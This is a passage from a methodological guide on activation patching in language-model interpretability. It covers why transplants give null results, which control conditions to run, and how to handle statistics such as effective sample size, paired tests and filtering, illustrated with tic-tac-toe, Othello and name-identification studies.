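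One solution is to add up the changes and the gaps before dividing, so that the tenth pair hardly affects the result. This gives 35.6 / 45.05 = 0.79. Another is to set a minimum gap. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) required the two runs to differ by at least one logit, and all of its pairs met this condition. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports one of its controls in plain logits because the clean and corrupted runs were nearly identical. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) instead counts how often the patched model still ranks the right text above the wrong one. This count is stable, but it hides partial effects.

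A small gap can also come from scoring too many outputs at once. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables. When the model had one row to predict, a transplant at the position for that row's label restored the output completely. With 64 rows, no single position restored much, and the gap was too small to give a valid score at any layer. The paper attributes this to averaging the measure over all the rows, which leaves each position with little influence on it, and scoring one row at a time reverses the null result.

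### The wrong token or the wrong layer

If the pair passes these checks, the next thing to check is the patch site. The simplest error is a position that is off by one, for instance because the tokeniser adds a marker at the start of only one text. Printing the token at the patch site in both runs usually reveals this. A pair that differs in one token also allows an exact test. Replacing that token's vector before the first layer is the same as editing the text, so the output must match the source's. If it doesn't, the code is copying to or from the wrong place.

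*Computation, Not Memory* includes a check in which the transplant should have no effect. It replaced the edited token's activation after the last layer, where no later layer could carry the change to the end of the text. As expected, the answer did not change.

A correctly aligned transplant can still appear to fail if it is made too early in the text. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* uses stories in which boxes swap contents, followed by a question about what one box holds. Transplants at the full stop after the swap affected only the box mentioned in the swap, while those at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect across all the boxes. This fits the evidence from other box stories that models assemble the state only when they reach the question.

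A transplant can also come too late, after the fact has moved to other positions. The prompts in *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) list options that each have a name and a description, and the base prompt has some names swapped. Copying the original names' activations into the base restored about 90% of the model's preference for the right description in the early layers, but this fell to 56%, 41%, 17% and then 0% at the last layer. Copying the names, descriptions and marker tokens together restored at least 86% at every layer. The descriptions alone restored almost nothing, so the information had presumably moved from the names to the markers. Transplanting only the names at the last layer would therefore wrongly suggest that the model ignores them.

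*MetaOthello* (2026) found a similar limit for a direct edit. It used a rotation to convert a network's activations from one version of Othello to another. This worked well throughout the game at layers 1 to 7. At layer 8, the last one, it worked well for the first prediction but worse as the game went on, because no layers remained to process the converted board.

Repeating the transplant at every layer and at several positions after the edit tests for both kinds of mistiming. Testing only widely spaced layers can miss the effect. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, transplants between tic-tac-toe boards changed nothing at layers 13, 17 and 21, but at layer 25 they switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs.

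### Several copies of the same fact

A sweep over single sites can miss a fact that the network stores in more than one place, because the copies that the transplant leaves alone still hold the old value. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this to the definition of a cause that transplants rely on, which is that A causes B if B would not have happened without A. In Mueller's example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. It would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this definition neither rock caused the damage. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

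Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show when each direction of patching finds a component. Suppose components A and B each have the value 1 in a story about a key and 0 in a story about a coin, and that component C makes the model answer "key" when its own value is 1. C might need both of them (AND) or only one (OR). Treat the key story as the clean input:

| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
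|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key story | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Key story with A from the coin story (noising) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin story | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin story with A from the key story (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With AND, noising either A or B alone changes the answer, but denoising either alone doesn't. With OR, denoising either alone changes the answer, but noising either alone doesn't. Replacing A and B together changes the answer in all four cases.

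After a null result, the researcher should swap the source and the base and try again. If that also fails, they should patch several sites at once. Many studies patch in only one direction. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. Those methods tend to miss components that feed an OR gate.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) explains that a transplant measures the sum of the component's own effect and its interaction with other components. When the two have opposite signs, they can cancel, making an important component appear to do nothing.

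In real networks, though, Mueller points out that several causes of one output usually add up, so each has a visible effect. Suppose three copies of a fact each contribute −1 to the logit difference in the base and +1 in the source, for totals of −3 and +3. Replacing one copy in the base raises its total to −1, so the answer stays the same and the pair counts as a miss, but R is 2/6 = 0.33. Replacing two copies changes the answer. Replacing the copies one at a time therefore shows each one's effect in a continuous measure such as R, but not in a count of changed answers.

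Removing a component isn't a conclusive test of whether the model uses the variable either. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that the effect of removing a component depends on what it contributes in the base, while the effect of a transplant depends on how far that contribution differs between source and base. If each of the three copies contributed +3 in the source instead of +1, replacing one would give a margin of −1 − 1 + 3 = +1 and change the answer. Removing one would give −2 and leave the answer the same.

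### Copies that act only as backups

Sometimes a second component does nothing until the first one fails. In Mueller's example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. This is called *preemption*, and researchers had already found it in language models. When they removed attention heads that copy the right name in indirect object identification, backup heads took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of a lost component's effect. The original component therefore looks less important than it is, but its effect can usually still be detected. The backup is harder to find because changing it alone has no effect.

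*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components by removing the main ones and measuring which others then matter more. The method recovered the known backup heads for indirect object identification and also worked on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The equivalent for a transplant is to keep the first site patched while testing the second.

When researchers patch sites cumulatively, the order can change how much each site appears to matter. Huang and colleagues added patches to their letter-counting network one site at a time. Two of the sites lay on the same path, and the second depended entirely on the first. Whichever they patched first accounted for the whole effect, and adding the other changed almost nothing. A null result for an added site may therefore mean only that an earlier patch had already changed the path it belongs to.

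In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports predictions for which a language model contains more than one group of components, each able to produce the answer alone. This was true of half of the predictions on which one of its methods succeeded. It finds these groups by switching off the rest of the model, so it doesn't show whether they all act at once in a normal run or some are only backups. In either case, patching one site at a time could miss them.

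The text also still describes the original state, so a model that reasons before answering can rebuild that state from it. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, the model did this on 40 histories where a transplant had changed its immediate answer. The only sign of the transplant was that the model's reasoning was about 40% longer than usual. A researcher who looked only at the final answers would have concluded that the model doesn't use the state. Asking for an immediate answer is a simple test for this.

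In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), patching more tokens turned a null result into a large effect. The experimenters placed vectors trained to influence the model in front of a logic problem, which changed the model's answer. They then tried to undo the change by patching in activations from a run without the vectors. Restoring only the problem's tokens had almost no effect in any of the three models, and restoring only the token where the model answers had almost no effect in two of them. Restoring every token of the prompt undid 74% to 82% of the change. This shows that the narrow patches failed because of where they were applied. It is weak evidence about which tokens matter, because replacing nearly the whole prompt would have a large effect anyway.

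### Effects that stop partway along a chain

Mueller also argues that the last event in a causal chain need not depend on the first, even if each event depends on the one before it. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder, and survival depended on ducking, but survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it anyway.

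A transplant at one site may change a second site that affects the answer but leave the answer the same, because the first site also triggers something that compensates. Mueller expects this to be common among individual neurons and attention heads. The exception is a bottleneck that all the information has to pass through, such as the whole residual stream between two layers.

Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier work had looked for the features that help it continue a numbered list. One feature in layer 3, which promotes the next number, seemed to have no causes in earlier layers. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on that feature instead of on the model's answer, and found a chain of earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, and then to increasing sequences.

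The same test works for a world state. If a transplant doesn't change the answer, the researcher can check whether it changed the activations at the next site in the proposed chain. If it did, the source's value reached at least that site, and the search for the problem can start there.

### When a null result does count

A null result is evidence against use when the researcher has ruled out these other explanations, and it applies only to the sites and questions tested. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, none of the 384 transplants produced the hybrid answer. Yet writing the starting state into the prompt corrected many of the models' errors, including all 50 of Qwen3.5-9B's, so the models could use the value when it came as text. The null result is some evidence that the tested sites don't hold a usable copy of the value, but the models may hold one elsewhere.

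Bogdan and Lindsey's null result is much stronger. They replaced Bob's tokens at every layer, so the transplant can't have come too early or too late. The same transplant at Alice's own tokens did make the model report the trait, so the pair and the question worked. The question was whether *anyone* had the trait, so one record of a tall character should have been enough for a "yes". Alice's own tokens still held her old trait, but that couldn't have prevented a "yes" if the model had been reading the record on Bob's tokens. It's reasonable to conclude that the model doesn't use the second copy, on Bob's tokens, for this question.

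Tang and colleagues make a similarly strong case that CodeLlama doesn't use the removal mark at the box number. They erased the mark one layer at a time, in all layers up to a given point, and in all layers after a given point. They also reversed the mark and strengthened the opposite one. None of this brought the removed object back, although erasing the mark at the object's name often did.

Edits at the box number can work, because erasing the mark for an *added* object there did make the model leave that object out. Redundancy doesn't explain the result, because if either mark had been enough to suppress the object, erasing the one at the name would have failed too. Nor did the model need both marks, since erasing the one at the box number would then have worked.

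## Which control conditions and statistics support the conclusion?

Tang and colleagues made a convincing case about CodeLlama's removal mark by ruling out the other explanations one at a time. Other explanations for a successful transplant need to be ruled out in the same way.

### 100 pairs of tic-tac-toe boards

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* used a small language model trained to name the best move in tic-tac-toe. The experimenters built 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one of the opponent's pieces. The same player was to move on both boards, and each board had a single best move, which differed between the two. The transplant overwrote the residual stream at the position where the model gives its answer.

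| Condition | Result in 100 pairs |
|---|---|
| No transplant | base's best move in 72, source's best move in 10 |
| Matched source, layers 13, 17 and 21 | no change in behaviour |
| Matched source, layer 25 of 28 | source's best move in 66 |
| Unrelated source | unrelated board's best move in 12 |

The first row shows that, without the transplant, the model plays the source's best move by mistake in 10 pairs. The transplant raises that count to 66, an increase of 56. The null results at the earlier layers show that overwriting this position doesn't automatically push the model towards the source's move.

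The unrelated source is harder to interpret. If the vector at layer 25 held a whole board or a finished move, an unrelated source should usually make the model play that source's best move too, but it did so in only 12 pairs. Perhaps that move was often illegal on the base board or belonged to the other player, and the last three layers still detected this from the text. The experiment doesn't test this. The 12 is also a poor baseline for the 66, because they are counts of different moves. A better baseline would be how often an unrelated source makes the model play the *matched* source's best move.

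Together, these controls make it very unlikely that chance or general disruption explains the result. They don't show whether the transplant transferred the board state or a move the model had already chosen, because with a minimal source both explanations predict the same answer. The transplant was at a late layer, so it's quite plausible that the model had already chosen its move. If the model is right about as often on the source boards as on the base boards, copying its final answer would give the source's best move in about 72 pairs, not far above 66.

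Other studies of spatial questions show why the layer matters. In *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), transplants at the final token in late layers recovered the answer in every model, which would also happen if the transplant simply copied a finished answer. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), transplants of a spatial state had their strongest effect in layers 14 to 18 and very little in the final layers, whereas a finished answer at the output position would have little effect in those middle layers and a strong effect in the final ones.

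A different source board would help. Number the squares 1 to 9 from the top left, and let X move next:

| Board | X's pieces | O's pieces | X's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5, 9 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Source with one O relocated | 5, 9 | 1, 4 | 7 |
| Source with one X relocated as well | 3, 9 | 1, 4 | 6 |

On the first two boards X has to block a line, and on the third X can win immediately. If a transplant from the third board transfers only the position of the O, the answer should be 7. If it copies the finished move, the answer should be 6. The answer should also be 6 if it transfers the whole board, as transplanting a whole vector might. Numbering the squares differently in the source and the base would show whether the vector holds a finished number. It still wouldn't show whether the vector holds the board or a chosen square that hasn't yet been converted to a number.

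### What each control excludes

| Control | Expected result if the variable moved | What this excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transplant (the base's own activations) | nothing changes | errors in the copying code | what the activations mean |
| Same-state source | the answer stays the same | effects of wording, length or order | whether the site holds the variable or the answer |
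| Source differing in another variable | the answer stays the same, if it doesn't depend on that variable | an effect from any change of state | whether the transplant copied the answer |
| Unrelated source | the matched source's answer is rare | disruption that happens to favour that answer | which part of the matched source mattered |
| Random vector of matched size | the predicted answer is rare | damage to the base's activation | which content the source supplied |
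| Other layers and positions | little effect where the hypothesis predicts none | an effect from overwriting any site | what the effective site holds |

The researcher can make a same-state source by rewording a story or by using two Othello move orders that lead to the same board. None of the six controls separates a variable from the answer that follows from it. Separating them requires a pair whose hybrid answer differs from the source's answer, or a source whose answer doesn't appear in the base.

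*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) combines two controls. The first uses sources that follow the same rule and have the same number of examples as the matched source, but contain different tokens. If a transplant from such a source still works, it must have carried something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The second patches an equal number of randomly chosen attention heads. The study credits the proposed heads only if the matched source beats both controls.

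The researcher has to score every control against the same target answer. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, the main transplant produced the hybrid answer in 0 of 384 trials, while transplants from random sources produced their own predicted answer in 16 of 112. At least 15 of those 16 matches existed before the transplant, because the transplant left the answer unchanged in 111 of the 112 trials. The higher match rate therefore doesn't show that the random sources worked better.

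### Three sources for the same base

The same study includes a second experiment, which asks whether activations from an easier prompt can repair the model's mistakes. In a typical problem, the model sees pictures of a room, has to count the cabinets, and then applies two changes to that count. The base is a problem of this kind that the model gets wrong, even though it can report the starting count. There are three kinds of source:

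- The *informative* source is the same problem with the correct starting count written into the prompt.
- The *sham* source contains the same number in the prompt, but labels it as an unrelated entry.
- The *success* source is a problem about another room, with the same kind of changes, that the model had solved.

The sham is the most useful control. An informative source might raise the right answer's probability merely because its text contains a helpful number. Subtracting the sham's effect rules out this explanation and leaves the effect of presenting the number *as the starting count*. The success source tests whether the transplant brings in another problem's answer.

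The experimenters also replayed runs to check their code. They compared outputs computed with and without stored intermediate results, and checked that replacing a token's activation with itself changed nothing. In the 384-trial experiment, one input produced the answer 11 with stored results and 12 without them. If rounding alone can change an answer, a changed answer after a transplant is weak evidence that the transplanted activation caused it. In the second experiment, they excluded 352 of the 6,144 planned transplants because they failed the replay check, and another 704 because they had no suitable success source.

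### When a random vector works just as well

In *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a control using a random vector of matched size overturned the natural interpretation of an experiment. The paper studies indirect object identification in Pythia models during training. The correct name after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is Mary, but early in training these models rank John above Mary.

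Their source replaced the second "John" with another name, such as Alice. They copied the activations at that word into the base over several layers, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. They then repeated the experiment with random vectors, scaling each to the length of the activation it replaced:

| Pythia-160M | No transplant | Change with matched source | Change with random vectors |
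|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | −0.753 | +0.953 | +0.920 |
| Fully trained | +3.790 | −4.123 | −4.126 |

Random vectors, which contain no name, had almost the same effect as the matched source. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the effect came from removing what was there before, not from anything the source supplied. Without the random vectors, the result could have been taken as evidence that the new name carried useful information into the base.

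If some attention heads copy a particular name, changing the name they read at its first mention should move their contribution towards the new name. One experiment changed only this name in the base. The heads' contribution moved away from the original name and towards the new one in all four models tested. Disruption is a poor explanation for this result, because a random vector has no name for the heads to copy.

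"Matched size" can mean several things. A random vector of the same length as the base's activation is almost perpendicular to it, so it lies about √2 times that length away. A closely matched source is usually much nearer. It is often fairer to match the size of the *change*:

h_control = h_base + ‖h_source − h_base‖ u,

where u is a random direction of length 1.

Even this doesn't settle what counts as equal strength. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the same patch using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The standard version changed the model's answer to the source's on 175 of 304 inputs. An alternative version of equal length missed 11 of these changes and added one on another input. When they instead scaled the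 alternative to shift the output probabilities by the same total amount as the standard version, every decision matched the standard version's. The second method uses the model's outputs to choose the scale, though, so close agreement is less surprising.

Random directions can also support a null result. In the tic-tac-toe study, the experimenters pushed activations along a direction for whose turn it was, and the model never switched from one player's moves to the other's. Random directions of the same size did disrupt the output at extreme strengths. Pushes of that size were therefore strong enough to affect the model, but the turn direction didn't control which player's moves it produced.

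### Requiring other facts to stay the same

Transplanting one variable should change the answers that depend on it and no others. RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities, measures how well a transplant does this. Suppose the base is about Paris, the source is about Tokyo, and the transplant should change only the continent. The *cause* score is the share of cases in which the model now places Paris in Asia. The *isolation* score is the share in which its answers about other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris, stay the same. RAVEL's overall score is the average of the two.

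Averaging the cause and isolation scores can hide a complete failure on one of them. A transplant that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect scores 100% for cause and 0% for isolation, while one that does nothing scores 0% and 100%, so both average 50%. Even when both scores are 80%, the share of pairs that pass both tests could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is better to report the two scores and that share.

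A minimal pair makes the isolation test too easy to pass. If the source moves the coin but leaves the drum where it was, copying the source's entire state won't change the answer about the drum. The test is informative only if the drum's location also differs between the source and the base.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) applies a similar double requirement to probabilities. The source states a constraint explicitly. One base describes a situation in which the constraint applies, and the other removes it. A transplant passes only if it shifts the log-probability gap between the right answer and the tempting shortcut by more than 1 in the first base, and by no more than 1 in either direction in the second. The experimenters fixed this threshold in advance so that they could not choose one to suit the results.

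Evidence that an intervention leaves other answers unchanged (isolation) is weak unless the intervention also changes the target answer (cause). In the second experiment of *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, the transplants damaged none of 42 answers about the starting state and none of 14 about another fact. But they also repaired none of the 17 wrong answers in the final test, so the lack of damage isn't evidence of a precise repair.

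### How many independent observations are there?

One template can produce thousands of pairs, but if its wording happens to suit the transplant, they will all benefit. Treating them as independent makes the result look too certain. If there are N observations in groups of m, the effective number is roughly

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. With 100 observations in groups of 20 and a ρ of only 0.1, N_eff is about 34.

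In the rhyming experiment in *Where's the Plan?*, the 63% success rate at layer 33 came from 5 pairs of prompts, with 20 sampled continuations for each pair. If all 100 continuations were independent, the 95% interval would be about 54% to 72%. The experimenters instead resampled whole pairs 10,000 times and got an interval of 48% to 78%. This interval is wider because the success rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs.

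Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because five pairs can form only 126 different resamples. A standard *t*-interval for five pairs with this much spread would run from about 39% to 87%. The main finding still holds, because the other large models in the study had rates near zero at the same position, but the size of the effect in Gemma-3-27B is quite uncertain.

Dahiya and Blondin had only three or four groups of templates, which made this problem harder. They resampled templates first and then items within each template, and also reported intervals that ignored the template groups. On their stricter measure, the effect of replacing the copying heads' outputs was positive in all four models, but the template-level interval excluded zero in only two.

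Null results need the same care. The 384 failed transplants in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* come from testing 24 sites on the same 16 pairs. If all 384 trials were independent, a true success rate above 0.8% would be unlikely (at the 95% level). But each site was tested on only 16 pairs, and 0 successes out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. The pairs also come from only ten families of problems, so that upper limit should be higher still.

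Reversing a pair adds little independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues used each sentence pair in both directions, which turned 252 pairs into 504 inputs, but they didn't count the reversed inputs as independent. They calculated uncertainty from groups of inputs that shared nouns.

In tic-tac-toe, some pairs may be rotations or reflections of others. The trained model chose corresponding moves on such boards only 56% to 58% of the time, so these pairs aren't exact repeats, but they aren't fully independent.

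### Comparing two conditions on the same bases

The tic-tac-toe study compares 66 successes with 12 using a test for two independent groups, and reports p < 10⁻¹⁴. But both counts come from the same 100 base boards, so a paired test is more appropriate. *McNemar's test* uses only the pairs in which exactly one condition succeeds. It counts the pairs where only the first succeeds, b, and those where only the second does, c, and tests whether the split is plausible if the two outcomes are equally likely.

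The study doesn't report b and c, but the totals limit them. In the least favourable case, the two conditions never succeed on the same board, so b is 66 and c is 12, and the p-value is still below 10⁻⁹. The choice of test therefore doesn't affect this conclusion. The mismatch between the target moves is a bigger problem.

The choice between a paired test and a test for independent groups can matter when effects are smaller. Suppose that a matched source succeeds on 30 of 50 bases and a control succeeds on 22, all among those 30. A test for independent groups gives p ≈ 0.11. The paired test gives p ≈ 0.008, because it uses only the eight bases where the results differ, and all eight favour the matched source.

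When *Where's the Plan?* computes an interval for the difference between two patch sites, it also uses the same prompt pairs for both sites in each resample, so a pair that is easy at both doesn't add noise to the difference.

### Choosing a site on some pairs and testing it on others

Researchers usually try many layers and positions and report the best one. Its score tends to be too high, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck. The 63% in the rhyming experiment is the highest rate from a sweep over every layer, and its interval doesn't account for picking the best layer.

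The second experiment in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* shows how to avoid this. The experimenters split their 80 scenes into 48 for finding promising sites and 32 for testing them. On the first 48, they tried 8 layers at 4 positions and measured how much more the informative source raised the log probability of the right answer than the sham did. The best site, at layer 9, gave a difference of +0.040, with an interval from 0.011 to 0.070.

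That result is misleading on its own, because five of the 32 intervals excluded zero and the sham did better in four of those five. On the new scenes, the layer 9 site gave +0.036, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.079, and repaired no answers. The estimate hardly changed, so there may be a real effect, but it would raise the right answer's probability by only about 4% of its value. The experimenters had fixed their criteria before looking at the new scenes, and they stopped after this test.

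This separation matters even more for a learned patch. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, choosing one direction means adjusting thousands of values, often more than there are training pairs. If every pair comes from one template, the search can exploit a quirk in that template's wording, and testing with new names in the same template won't reveal this. The test pairs should therefore come from templates that weren't used for training or for choosing the layer.

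Dahiya and Blondin did something similar when choosing attention heads. They screened all the heads on one set of prompts, ranked those that passed on a second set, and fixed the selection. They divided the remaining names and templates into two groups, one for computing the replacement vectors and one for measuring the effect. Their patch wasn't learned, but the same division would suit a learned patch.

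### Pairs lost to filtering

Most studies keep only the pairs that the model answers correctly, for good reason. But the filter changes the population that the result describes. Zhang and colleagues report how many sentence pairs were left at each stage of their main comparison in Gemma-2-9B:

| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| All the pairs they wrote | 1,984 |
| Correct answers, aligned tokens and an accurate feature version of the activations | 337 |
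| A second way of computing the features also qualifies | 325 |
| The constructed patches meet the limits on size and accuracy | 320 |
| Every version preserves the model's behaviour | 252 |

The last step keeps 252 of 320 pairs (79%), but those 252 are only 13% of the original 1,984. If a transplant succeeded in 90% of the 252 pairs and we knew nothing about the others, the success rate could be anywhere from 71% to 92% among the 320 pairs, and from 11% to 99% among all 1,984.

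The study also has evidence that filtering inputs can select for easy cases. To compare two patches, Zhang and colleagues had to scale one until its overall effect on the output matched the other's, and some inputs failed because no scale in the allowed range worked. When they widened the range, 139 of 203 failed searches succeeded. The newly matched inputs generally showed larger differences between the patches than the original ones, so the first filter had made the patches look more alike than they were. In a comparison about gender, only 16 of 40 inputs passed, and one sentence type was eliminated completely.

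The tic-tac-toe study kept pairs whether or not the model played the base's best move, and the model missed that move in 28 of them. Keeping these pairs avoids one kind of selection, but a transplant may then fail only because the model didn't know the source's best move. Reporting the success rate for all pairs and for those where the model answered both source and base correctly would show how much filtering by correctness matters.

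### What a paper should report

- One complete source and base, with the hybrid prediction and the answer that each rival explanation predicts.
- The number of pairs left after each filter, and the model's answers on the pairs that it removed.
- The model's accuracy on the sources and bases, and how often it gives the target answer without a transplant.
- Every layer and position tested, including the failures, and which pairs the researchers used to choose the site they report.
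- The result of each control, scored against the same target answer as the main transplant.
- How often other facts stayed the same, and whether they differed between the source and the base.
- The number of separate templates, stories or boards as well as the number of transplants, and which of these the intervals treat as independent.
- The counts b and c whenever two conditions use the same bases.
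- Any planned transplants that didn't run or failed a replay check, with the reason.
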